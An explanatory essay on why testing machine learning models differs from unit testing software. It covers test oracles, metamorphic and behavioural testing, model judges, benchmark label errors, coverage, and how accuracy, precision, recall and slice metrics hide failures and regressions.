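# Why testing machine learning models differs from unit testing software: metrics, nondeterminism and hardware-dependent outputs

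## What a unit test assumes and what a trained model is

Software testing means running a program under chosen conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do. The smallest and most common kind is the unit test, an automatic check that one piece of code returns the expected result for a chosen input. Large projects accumulate thousands of unit tests, and many require all of them to pass before accepting a change. In machine learning, engineers collect example inputs with the outputs they want, and an algorithm finds a procedure that comes close to reproducing those outputs. Spam filters and chatbots are made this way. They also need testing, but they lack much of what unit tests rely on.

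Here is a unit test for a function that adds sales tax. Amounts are in whole cents, and a $50.00 purchase taxed at 8% should come to $54.00.

```python
def add_sales_tax(price_cents, rate_percent):
    return price_cents + price_cents * rate_percent // 100

def test_add_sales_tax():
    assert add_sales_tax(5000, 8) == 5400
```

pytest's *Anatomy of a test*, part of the manual for a Python testing tool, divides a test into four steps: arrange, act, assert and clean up. This example has nothing to arrange or clean up. It calls the function (the act) and compares the result with 5400 (the assertion). Art of Unit Testing (2011) defines a unit test as automated code that invokes a unit of work and "checks a single assumption" about its behaviour. That check depends on four further assumptions, so ordinary that programmers rarely mention them.

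The test assumes that somebody has written down what the function should do. Tax rules state the rate and how to round, so the programmer can work out the right output, 5400, by hand before running the code. (Testers use the term test oracle for whatever decides whether an output is correct; here it is a stored number.) The programmer also assumes that the same input always gives the same output, so one run is enough, and that a failure points to a fault someone can repair. Suppose the rules say to round to the nearest cent. The tax on a 99-cent item is 7.92 cents, but the function above drops the fraction and gives a total of 106 instead of 107. A test at 99 cents would fail, the programmer would correct the rounding, and every total that was right before would still be right.

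The $50.00 test passes despite that fault, which illustrates the warning in *Model Testing beyond Accuracy*, a set of university lecture slides, that tests cannot guarantee the absence of bugs. A unit test covers very little, but the code must be correct in every case it covers. Kästner (2025) points out in *Machine Learning in Production* that nobody accepts a calendar function that computes the next day correctly for only 99 percent of dates. One wrong date is a bug, even if the team decides that fixing it is not worth the money.

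### From examples to parameters

A phishing filter separates a company's legitimate incoming email from fraudulent messages that try to steal passwords or money. A toy version could score each email using three yes-or-no facts. The score starts at −2, gains 2.5 if a link leads somewhere other than the address it displays, gains 1 if the word "urgent" occurs, and loses 3 if the recipient has written to the sender before. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns the total s into a probability that the email is phishing, and the filter quarantines anything above 0.5. An "urgent" email from a stranger with a misleading link scores 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82, so the filter quarantines it.

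The four numbers are the model's parameters, or weights. In a real filter, a training program sets them rather than a person. It starts with arbitrary values and runs the formula on thousands of emails that people have already labelled. It then measures how far the probabilities are from the labels, adjusts each weight to reduce the error, and repeats. *Don't Mock Machine Learning Models In Unit Tests* describes the difference in two equations. In software, input data plus handcrafted logic gives the expected output, while in machine learning, input data plus expected output gives learned logic.

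Engineers keep some of the labelled emails out of training and use them as a test set, to catch a model that has merely memorised quirks of the emails it was trained on. The parameters stay fixed after training, and running the model on a new email is called inference.

A language model works on the same principle with far more parameters, often billions. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its basic training task is to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Given any text, it computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, with higher logits for likelier continuations. A formula then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which the next token after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33,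 "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. If those four tokens were the whole vocabulary, logits of 2.00, 1.71, 0.92 and 0.30 would produce these probabilities.

To write text, the program samples: it draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the whole calculation again for the next token. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. The program divides every logit z by the temperature T before converting, so that each token's probability is proportional to e^(z/T). For the four tokens above, that gives:

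| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58% | 33% | 7% | 2% |
| 1 | 44% | 33% | 15% | 8% |
| 2 | 35% | 30% | 20% | 15% |

As the temperature falls towards zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Programs can't divide by zero, so at "temperature 0" they skip the random draw and always take the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. At temperature 1, two runs would agree on the token after "thanks for" only about a third of the time (0.44² + 0.33² + 0.15² + 0.08² = 0.33), and a long answer involves hundreds of such draws.

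### Which assumptions fail

The phishing filter does not meet the assumption of a written specification. Its makers can describe the task as "flag phishing", but nobody can write a rule that correctly classifies every possible email. If they could, they would program the rule instead of training a model. The assumption of a known answer holds for the emails in the test set, which people have labelled, but not for new emails. Repeatability mostly holds, since the filter does the same arithmetic on the same email each time.

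When a trained model gets a case wrong, there may be no faulty line of code to repair. Suppose a new payroll provider sends the staff a genuine email marked "urgent", with a link that passes through a tracking service. It scores 1.5, the same as the phishing email above, and is quarantined. The code has run as written, but the formula receives the same inputs for both emails, so no choice of the four parameters gets both right. A larger model that takes in more facts about each email might separate them, but training it would move all the parameters together and could make it misclassify some emails that came out right before. Kästner makes the same point with a model that detects cancer in medical images, saying that engineers would not reject it over one wrong image and that being right on 90 percent of a test set might be pretty good.

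A language model that writes long answers to customers' questions, such as how to dispute a bill, breaks all four assumptions. The only specification of a good answer is a general description. The test cannot store a single right output, because many differently worded replies would serve the customer equally well and an exact comparison would reject nearly all of them. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications*, name this open-ended output as one of the main differences from traditional software. Sampling makes the reply vary from run to run. Greedy decoding removes that randomness, but rounding in computer arithmetic can still change a reply when the server handles other requests at the same time. When one paragraph in a long answer is wrong, nobody can identify the parameter responsible.

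### Four things people mean by "testing the model"

Part of the confusion around this subject comes from the word "model", which people use for at least four different objects. For the phishing filter, the tests might look like this:

| Object under test | A typical test |
|---|---|
| The surrounding code | Check that the function that extracts links from an email returns the right links |
| One fixed set of weights | Score the trained filter on 5,000 labelled emails from the test set |
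| The training procedure | Train the filter five times from different random starting points and compare the scores |
| The served system | Send test emails through the company's live mail server and see which ones land in quarantine |

Ordinary unit tests work well on the code around a model. *How to Test Machine Learning Code and Systems* (Yan, 2020) compares a unit test with a test of a trained model, using a small model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. One test checks that a hand-written formula, given eight particular labels, returns 0.219 to three decimal places. Another checks only that the trained model's accuracy on the test set exceeds 0.82, regardless of which passengers it misclassifies.

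The training procedure is distinct from the trained model because it can produce many different sets of weights. A good score for one trained filter applies only to that filter's weights, and next month's training run may not do as well. Google's *Production ML systems*, a course for engineers, therefore treats reproducible training and the quality of a new model version as separate things to check.

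The served system is the broadest of the four. It includes the weights, the program that runs them, the chips, the sampling settings and, for a language model, the harness, which is the prompts, tools and memory around it. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a method for checking whether a vendor runs the model it advertises, tests "a *served model instance*, not weights in isolation" because a vendor can switch numerical formats or machines without changing the model's name. Outputs can differ even when the weights are identical. In *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026), changing only how many requests the computer processed together altered the greedy choice of token on 1.0% of prompts. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) adds another source of differences, the network settings that determine which version of a model each customer gets.

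A good result for one of these objects need not hold for another. In March and April 2026, for example, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that it had become worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the models. Anthropic had lowered the default for how long the model reasons before answering. It had added an instruction to the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's text) to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. It had also shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the assistant kept losing the reasons for its earlier steps.

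The service that gives other developers direct access to the same models was unaffected throughout, so a test of the weights through that route would have passed while the product was getting worse. The clearing bug, which was in the surrounding code, passed unit tests, end-to-end tests and several code reviews, partly because it appeared only in stale sessions. Several weeks of internal testing had detected no loss of quality from the system prompt. Anthropic found the damage only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

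Losing repeatability can hide a failure even when it has a repairable cause. The bug in that story was an ordinary fault of the kind unit tests exist to catch, and engineers fixed it in the ordinary way, but the first complaints were difficult to tell apart from the normal spread of user feedback. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a similar case from the year before. A routing error at first sent about 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers, and the early reports again looked like normal variation.

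### How much of the difference is one of degree

Comparing a chatbot with a sales tax function can exaggerate this contrast, because plenty of conventional software is nothing like a sales tax function.

Complete specifications are rare in practice, as Kästner acknowledges, and engineers rely on vague descriptions and a lot of conversation. Testers may also not know the correct output. For example, people write a program to simulate the airflow over a wing because they don't already have the result. Even a short function can have this problem. The slides of *Model Testing beyond Accuracy* show question marks where a test should state the prime factors of 15,485,863.

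Conventional software is not always repeatable either. When two parts of a program update the same bank balance at the same time, the result may depend on which finishes first. Programmers have long complained of flaky tests, which pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) likens testing AI agents to this problem. Other programs use random numbers on purpose, to shuffle cards or to estimate a quantity from many random trials. Ma and colleagues answer that engineers can usually control such effects in conventional software, for instance by forcing operations into a fixed order. That is true, but engineers can also switch off a language model's sampling, so the difference is one of degree.

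Kästner argues that the issue is "the lack of a specification, not statistical noise", since most models are deterministic at inference. His example is a cancer classifier, and noise is a real problem for a chatbot, but his argument still applies. Even if the chatbot always gave the same answer to the question about the disputed bill, no document would settle whether that answer was right.

Vague specifications are common in all kinds of software, so vagueness alone doesn't show that trained models are different in kind. Like the trained filter, a hand-written one whose only rule is to quarantine every email with a misleading link will make mistakes, as its author expects. But a tester can check separately whether the code carries out the rule, which software engineers call verification, and whether the rule is good at catching phishing, which they call validation. A tester can also do both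 for the airflow simulation, because its equations determine what the program should compute, even if nobody knows the result in advance.

The first question barely applies to the trained filter. Engineers can verify the code that multiplies and adds, but nobody stated beforehand the rule that the parameters implement, and the parameters are the only statement of it. When the filter quarantines the payroll email, it does something its makers did not want, but it does not violate any rule they wrote. That leaves validation. A single email is little evidence of whether a filter is good enough for the company's mail, so the judgement has to rest on how often the filter errs over many emails, and on which ones.

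Teams can recover a little of the strictness of unit testing by choosing inputs on which they will tolerate almost no errors. The slides give the example of a voice assistant hearing "call mom" and describe a set of such inputs as the closest equivalent to unit tests. This works because someone has written down what should happen for those few inputs.

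## Deciding whether an output is correct

A test oracle determines whether an output is correct. In the sales tax example, it was a stored number. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden's work in 1978. It defines an oracle as a rule that accepts or rejects a program's behaviour, though the rule may give no verdict on some inputs. The paper calls an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. Most oracles lack at least one of these properties. A test that compares a chatbot's reply word for word with one good stored reply is sound but incomplete, because it rejects nearly every other good reply.

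A specification defines what a program should do for every input, while an oracle only has to determine whether a given output is correct. The equations behind the airflow simulation are a specification, but they don't give the tester a correct output to compare against. Conversely, an experienced security employee can often recognise a phishing email without being able to write down the rule she used.

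Sometimes a tester can easily get an oracle by starting from the answer and constructing the input. *Model Testing beyond Accuracy* gives the example of testing a function that finds prime factors: a tester multiplies 2, 3, 7, 7 and 52,673 to get 15,485,862, then checks that the function recovers those five primes. Similarly, developers of self-driving cars render a street scene with a pedestrian at a known position and check whether the vision model finds the pedestrian. Kästner notes that this requires a realistic simulator, which may not be feasible to build for cancer images.

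### Are trained models untestable?

In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if no oracle exists, or if deciding whether an output is right would take the tester an extraordinary amount of time. Her examples included programs written to find an answer nobody knows, and programs that produce more output than anyone could check. One remedy she discussed was the pseudo-oracle, a second program written independently for the same task. If their outputs differ, at least one of the programs is wrong.

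Trained models look like an extreme case. The lecture slides include the question "ML Models = Untestable Software?" and cover the usual remedies. Writing out expected outputs by hand takes too much work at scale, there is usually no correct program to compare with, and checking for crashes finds little because models fail in other ways. The argument is that a trained model has no specification, so it has no oracle, and so it cannot be tested.

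Nobody has a complete specification of phishing, but people have fragments of one, such as the rule that the verdict on an email should not depend on whether the sender is called Maria or Aisha. A test can have an oracle, meaning a way to decide whether an output is correct, without a complete specification. The security employee is an oracle, though she has no specification. Later events can also serve as one. For example, a biopsy shows whether a patient had cancer, and a bank eventually learns that a transfer was fraudulent.

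*Testing machine learning based systems* (Riccio, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 70 studies, points out that tests without any oracle can only detect crashes. But a partial oracle is enough to test part of a model's behaviour.

Only Weyuker's point about the effort of checking outputs still holds. A large company's filter may process millions of emails, of which its staff can label perhaps a few thousand. The substitutes below reduce that effort, but each has a drawback.

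### Human labels

The most common oracle for a trained model is a label that a person has attached to an input. Labels can catch any mistake a person would recognise, including ones nobody anticipated. But they only cover labelled inputs, and the people who assign them make mistakes or disagree.

Some inputs have no single right label. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (Seca, 2021) describes a picture of a bucket of oranges. "Bucket" and "oranges" are both defensible labels, but if only "bucket" is accepted, a model that answers "oranges" is marked wrong.

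### Metamorphic relations

Metamorphic testing needs no labels. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then compares the two outputs. For a model f, an input change g and the expected output change h, the tester checks that f(g(x)) = h(f(x)). For the phishing filter, g could replace the sender's first name throughout the email, and h would leave the verdict unchanged. In an example from Kästner, the output may move in only one direction. If two customers differ only in income, a credit model should not give the one with the higher income a lower limit.

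Suppose the tester changes the name in 10,000 unlabelled emails and the verdict flips in 120. If the relation is valid, the filter must have been wrong on one version of each of the 120, although the test can't determine which. In conventional software, a single violation would count as a bug. Kästner writes that testers of models usually measure how often violations occur and treat that rate as a kind of accuracy score.

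A filter that lets every email through would pass this test, because its verdict never changes. Metamorphic testing therefore detects inconsistency but misses any mistake the model makes consistently. The assumed relation can also be false. If the new first name is the chief executive's, the email may now be an impersonation, and the verdict should change. A fairness test that swaps "he" for "she" in a loan application can also miss bias, because other details that correlate with gender stay the same.

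The test code can also have bugs. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a check of whether models' answers stayed the same when the format of a multiple-choice question changed. The code that made the change recorded a new label style, but the code that built the prompt never read it. On two of the benchmarks, 100% of the "changed" questions reached the model unchanged, so the check compared each question with itself. Testers can guard against this by confirming that the original and changed inputs differ.

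### CheckList and behavioural test suites

A behavioural test suite is a collection of small test sets, each checking one thing the model should be able to do. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu et al., 2020) introduced the best-known example, CheckList, for language models. Many of its examples concern sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether text is positive or negative. The behaviours it tests include understanding negation, ignoring typos and web addresses, and giving more weight to the author's opinion than to other people's, as in "Some people think you are excellent, but I think you are nasty."

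CheckList has three types of test. The first checks for a known answer on simple inputs, the second checks that a harmless change to the input doesn't change the output, and the third checks that a meaningful change to the input shifts the output in the expected direction. The last two are metamorphic relations. For known answers, testers can write a template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" and fill it from word lists. Ten negations, ten verbs and ten things give 1,000 sentences, such as "I didn't love the food", and the template supplies the label for all of them.

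In one of the paper's user studies, a team responsible for a commercial sentiment model found new bugs with CheckList even though it had already tested the model extensively. In another, practitioners with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it. The models are long out of date, but it still matters that good average scores on ordinary test data had hidden failures on simple sentences.

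Kästner calls this "essentially a form of unit testing", and it is the closest that model testing comes to unit testing software. The difference is that testers expect most of the negation sentences to pass rather than all of them. The suite also covers only behaviours that somebody thought to include, and its template sentences are tidier than what customers write, so a model could handle "I didn't love the food" every time and still misread a sarcastic review.

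### Running the output when it is code

If the output is a computer program, the tester can run it. For example, if a developer asks a language model to write the sales tax function, unit tests can check what the code does, so nobody needs to specify what it should look like. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark (a shared test set for comparing models), works this way. It gives a model a real problem report from an open-source project and runs tests on the model's repair.

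This oracle can miss errors that its tests don't check for. For example, the $50.00 test from the previous section would accept a function that rounds incorrectly. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to SWE-bench and exposed incorrect repairs that the original tests had accepted, according to the summary in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026).

Tests can also be too strict. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that prints the right content but fails because the expected text ends with a line break. In another example, the instructions ask only for sorted records, but the test requires descending order and a second sorting rule, so passing depends on guessing both requirements.

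### A second model as judge

A reply to a customer disputing a bill can't be checked by running it or by comparing it with a single stored answer. Developers often give the question and the reply to another language model and ask it to judge the reply, sometimes with a reference answer or a marking guide. This costs far less than using a human judge, and the model can accept a correct answer that is worded unexpectedly.

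That flexibility helps even in physics. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed answers that benchmarks had marked wrong. In one case the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the answer key had the equal expression √6P/18, but the automatic grader compared their form and gave zero. On the two benchmarks with rule-based graders, the reviewers blamed the grader in 88 of 130 cases. On UGPhysics, where a model judge assists the rules, they blamed it in 3 of 22. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so the comparison only suggests that the judge helps.

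Judges also make mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite 2023 research in which strong judges agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time on open-ended chat. They also cite a 2025 study of systematic biases in judges, such as sensitivity to the order and length of the answers. A judge may share weaknesses with the model it assesses. Kästner raises the same problem with pseudo-oracles. Programmers who write the same program independently often make similar mistakes, and so do models with the same training data.

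Even an unbiased judge distorts scores. Suppose it rejects 5% of good replies and accepts 20% of bad ones. A model whose replies are good 90% of the time will score 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 87.5%, and a model at 70% will score 72.5%, so the real gap of 20 points shrinks to 15. If the judge also favours long replies, its error rates will differ between models and it may rank them incorrectly. Developers have to compare the judge's verdicts with human ones on a sample to find these error rates, so this method still requires some human labels, though fewer.

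### When the answer key is wrong

A wrong expected value in a unit test usually doesn't last long, because the test fails and a programmer traces the failure to the test itself. Benchmarks lack this protection because people expect a model to miss some questions, so few investigate each miss.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They used an algorithm to find suspicious labels and then had people check them. They also found that smaller models sometimes did better than larger ones on the corrected examples, perhaps because the larger ones had learned to reproduce patterns in the labelling mistakes.

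*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces some of these errors to older datasets whose labels later benchmarks copied without checking. Item response theory comes from exam design, where statisticians use it to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of candidates together. Of the questions the method flagged, 81% had a wrong or subjective label, compared with 3% of the rest.

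Current benchmarks can be much worse than the 2021 average. Ansari and colleagues examined six benchmarks that developers use to test models on advanced physics. Of 308 cases that had been counted as model mistakes, the reviewers attributed 194 to the question or its stored answer, 95 to the grader, and only 19 to the model. One faulty question asked for the energy of a magnetic system without specifying which convention to use, although two standard conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four.

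On HLE-Physics, the physics part of the Humanity's Last Exam benchmark, the reviewers removed 86 of 202 questions (43%) as defective. The true share of defective questions could be higher, because they reviewed only the 98 questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. The table gives average accuracy over four attempts, before and after the corrections, on three of the six benchmarks.

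| Benchmark | Questions | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6-Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 39.5% → 87.6% | 26.5% → 90.2% | 46.5% → 89.9% |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 78.3% → 87.8% | 83.0% → 92.1% | 86.5% → 90.9% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.0% → 75.7% | 47.3% → 78.7% | 41.0% → 64.9% |

GPT-5.6-Sol moved from last place to first on PHYBench and from second to first on UGPhysics. I would not put much weight on the new order, because the lead on PHYBench is 0.3 points and the reviewers removed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, which favours it over the other two models.

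The rise in scores is better supported on PHYBench than on HLE-Physics. Most of the PHYBench rise came from better grading. Even if GPT-5.6-Sol had failed all 13 removed questions, it would have scored about 78% on the original 100, three times its first result. On HLE-Physics, the number of questions the model got right barely changed. The score rose almost entirely because 86 questions were removed, so the increase depends on the reviewers' judgement that those questions were defective.

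Wang and colleagues ran a much larger audit by using a model, Claude Opus 4.7, as the auditor. It examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported a major defect in 25.7% of them, ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment. These defects include unclear instructions and broken software environments as well as wrong answers. The auditor also makes mistakes. People checked 56 of its major findings and fully confirmed 73% of them. If that rate held for all its major findings, roughly a fifth of the tasks would have a major defect. Removing the tasks it flagged changed the ranking of models and raised average performance on SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened version of SWE-bench, by 9.9%.

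### What a faulty key does near 100%

If 30 of the 1,000 stored answers in a benchmark are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 97.0%. A weaker model that answers 960 of the other 970 questions correctly, and happens to match the wrong stored answer on 15 of the 30, scores 97.5% and ranks above the perfect model.

The same 30 mislabeled questions account for few of a weak model's apparent errors. If the model answers half of all the questions correctly and never matches a wrong stored answer, 515 of its answers are marked wrong, and only 15 of those (3%) are right. A strong model that makes 10 real mistakes, all on correctly labeled questions, has 40 answers marked wrong, and 30 of those (75%) are right. As models improve, a fixed number of bad labels accounts for a larger share of their apparent errors.

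*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) audited ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of difficult images, and found that 42% to 48% of the errors made by the five most accurate models were on images it flagged as mislabelled. A developer who studied those errors to improve a model would spend nearly half the time on images the model may have classified correctly.

A model can score higher than the share of benchmark labels that are correct only by agreeing with some wrong labels, so such a score is a warning sign. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* reports a possible case involving a reward model, a type of model that developers use to score other models' answers during training. This reward model agreed with the detected wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have seen the benchmark in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

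### Whether the tests cover enough

A perfect oracle would still leave open whether the tester has tried enough inputs. Testers call this test adequacy. In conventional software, the usual measure is code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. Take a function that works out a delivery charge in cents, with free standard delivery on orders of $50.00 or more:

```python
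def delivery_charge(order_cents, express):
    if express:
        return 1500
    if order_cents >= 5000:
        return 0
    return 499
```

A test with a $20.00 order and standard delivery runs three of the five lines inside the function. The other two, which return 1500 and 0, don't run, so the test can't reveal a fault in them. Full coverage takes two more tests, but it does not show that the code is right. For example, the $50.00 test runs every line of the sales tax function but misses the rounding fault.

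Code coverage provides almost no information about a trained model. Riccio and colleagues explain that the code is usually a plain sequence of library calls, and a single input runs all of it. Testing the phishing filter on one email would therefore achieve full coverage.

*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting neurons instead of lines of code. A neuron is a small unit of a network that combines numbers from other units into a new one. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. Unlike code coverage, it varies between test sets and between networks. The 10,000 test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

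The analogy with code is weak, however. A fault in a line of code can't show up until the line runs, so tests that never run the line can't find the fault. A model's mistakes usually arise from many neurons acting together, and activating each neuron once, on different inputs, tests few of the combinations.

The evidence on coverage metrics is mostly unfavourable too. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its finding in its title, where robustness means a model's ability to withstand small changes to its input. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) measured neuron coverage and several refinements of it on many subsets of test inputs, and compared the results with the number of faults each subset revealed. It concluded that coverage metrics are "not a good indicator of fault detection".

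Other researchers have had better results with different measures. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) reports that a criterion based on the combined outputs of a whole layer of neurons correlates strongly with fault-finding. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) found that tests covering more of a network's "critical pathways" failed more often. Neither result supports the original measure, which counts active neurons. The 2021 paper also criticises some earlier refinements because they seem to respond to artificial distortions of an image whether or not the distortions expose a fault.

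Kästner judges that no practically meaningful equivalent of code coverage has emerged for models, and that searching directly for inputs that break a metamorphic relation usually works better than trying to activate more neurons. Teams use rules of thumb for the number of test examples, such as hundreds for a quick check and thousands for confidence in an accuracy figure. They can also list the behaviours and groups of users that matter and see which have no tests. If outsiders who try to break the model keep finding problems that the tests missed, the list is too short.

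## What an aggregate metric measures and what it hides

A metric turns a model's results on many examples into one number. Usually each example gets a score and the metric is the average. For accuracy, the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so accuracy is the share of examples the model gets right.

A unit test suite also combines ones and zeros, but it passes only if every test passes, so its result is the lowest score rather than the average. In an average, a success can offset a failure. If a phishing filter starts to miss one email and starts to catch another, its accuracy stays the same.

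Practitioners accept some errors because requiring none would rule out every model, just as the payroll email would rule out the toy filter. A filter that makes mistakes can still be much better than no filter. A test that every model fails also can't help practitioners choose between models, whereas they can rank models by an average.

### Accuracy, precision and recall

Suppose a company tests two phishing filters on 10,000 emails, of which 200 are phishing. The first filter flags nothing, so it is right about the 9,800 genuine emails and is 98% accurate. The second catches 180 of the phishing emails but also flags 490 genuine ones, so it is right about 180 + 9,310 = 9,490 emails and is 94.9% accurate. Accuracy ranks the first filter higher even though it catches no phishing.

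Two other metrics separate the two kinds of error. Recall is the share of phishing emails that the filter catches, here 180/200 = 90%, compared with 0% for the filter that flags nothing. Precision is the share of flagged emails that are phishing, here 180/670 = 27%. Both are still averages, but over fewer emails.

The filter's precision is only 27% mainly because phishing is rare. It wrongly flags 5% of genuine emails. If half of the 10,000 emails were phishing, the same error rates would produce 4,500 correct flags and 250 wrong ones, a precision of 95%. Precision on a test set with unusually many phishing emails is therefore a poor estimate of precision in a real inbox.

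### The threshold and the cost of each error

The filter computes the probability that each email is phishing and flags the email if that probability is above a decision threshold, which has been 0.5 so far. Raising the threshold reduces the number of emails flagged. Recall then falls or stays the same, and precision usually rises. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.9 the filter catches 150 phishing emails and wrongly flags 50 genuine ones.

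Which setting is better depends on what the errors cost. At a bank, a missed phishing email might cost $100 on average and a false alarm $2, because an employee can quickly release the email from quarantine. At a shop that takes orders by email, a miss might cost only $20, but a false alarm could delay an order and cost $50.

| Filter | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Cost to the bank | Cost to the shop |
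|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 98.0% | undefined | 0% | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 94.9% | 27% | 90% | $2,980 | $24,900 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 99.0% | 75% | 75% | $5,100 | $3,500 |

The bank should choose the least accurate of the three options. Compared with flagging nothing, the 0.5 threshold prevents 180 misses but adds 490 false alarms, so it is worth using if a miss costs more than about 2.7 times (490/180) as much as a false alarm. Accuracy, precision and recall don't take the relative cost of the two errors into account. Accuracy treats them as equally bad, which is wrong for both companies.

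If the filter's probabilities were reliable, each company could calculate its best threshold by dividing the cost of a false alarm by the combined cost of a false alarm and a missed phishing email. That gives 0.02 for the bank and 0.71 for the shop. But this filter's probabilities are too high. More than half of the emails it flags at a threshold of 0.5 should be phishing, but only 27% are. The companies would do better to try several thresholds on labelled emails and add up the costs, as in the table.

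### A weak slice

A slice is a part of the test set that testers score separately, such as one language or one patient group. Overall accuracy is the average of the slices' accuracies, weighted by size, so the model can do very badly on a small slice without lowering overall accuracy much. If 5% of a company's emails are in Portuguese and the filter gets 60% of those right and 97% of the rest, its overall accuracy is about 95%.

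In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays and tested it on 22,281 images. It was 87% accurate, but its recall was 47%, so it missed more than half of the enlarged hearts. Accuracy was similar for men (88%) and women (87%). The researchers then formed 15 slices with a clustering algorithm, which groups similar images without being told what to look for, and found that accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across them.

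In the 61% slice, the model reported an enlarged heart in 98% of the images that had one and 98% of those that didn't. This result is partly an artefact, because the algorithm used the model's predictions to form the slices and could simply have grouped together images that the model had flagged.

Another slice, made up disproportionately of men with a high body mass index, is more worrying. The model was 89% accurate there, slightly better than overall, but found only about 10% of the enlarged hearts. (The slice contains few enlarged hearts, so the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 0% to 20%.) Like the filter that flags nothing, the model scored well by nearly always answering no, so a tester who compared only accuracy across slices would have missed the problem.

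### Equal scores, different failures

Two models that each answer 70% of questions correctly have the same average score, but they may fail on the same 30% or on completely different questions.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, compared language models' answers on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Pairs of models with similar accuracy gave different answers on 16% to 66% of the questions. Among models that scored above 60%, the range was 16% to 38%. These figures include questions where both models chose different wrong answers, so they overstate how often one model was right and the other was wrong.

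Models' mistakes also overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and more often when the models were accurate. Replacing a model with another that has the same score will therefore fix some failures, keep others and introduce new ones.

How a model's errors are distributed matters even to someone who cares only about totals. Yang and Wang simulated a study in which a model reads 10,000 patients' notes and records who had a bad reaction to a drug. The drug's true effect on the risk of a reaction was 1.0, in the units of their statistical model. A model that was 85% accurate and made its mistakes at random led to an estimate of 0.62. Two models that were about 94% accurate led to worse estimates, 0.37 and 1.43, because one mostly missed reactions among treated patients and the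 other mostly missed them among untreated patients.

A milder version of the problem occurs in real data. When eight language models marked children's essays from a trial of a literacy programme, the estimated benefit of the programme ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, depending on the model. With human markers, it was 0.44.

### An update that raises the average and breaks old cases

A regression is a case that worked before a change and fails after it. In conventional software, when a change makes an old test fail, developers normally fix the problem before accepting the change. A model update can cause hundreds of regressions and still raise the average score.

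*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares old and new versions of small language models question by question. Accuracy on 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions rose by 2.1 percentage points from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B to its Qwen3-8B, but the new model failed 365 (29%) of the 1,245 questions that the old one had answered correctly. One of these asked for the loudest animal on Earth, and the new model chose the howler monkey instead of the blue whale. The new model also correctly answered about 428 questions that the old one had got wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the old model nearly always solved, the new model failed only 31 (2.6%) of the 1,196 that the old one had answered correctly.

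*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) points out that an apparent loss can be a lucky guess that later turns into a wrong answer, so some of these losses may be due to chance. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options. By a rough calculation, if the old model guessed blindly whenever it didn't know the answer, about 195 of its 1,245 correct answers were lucky. A new model that guessed afresh on those questions would lose about 175 of them, nearly half of the 365 losses.

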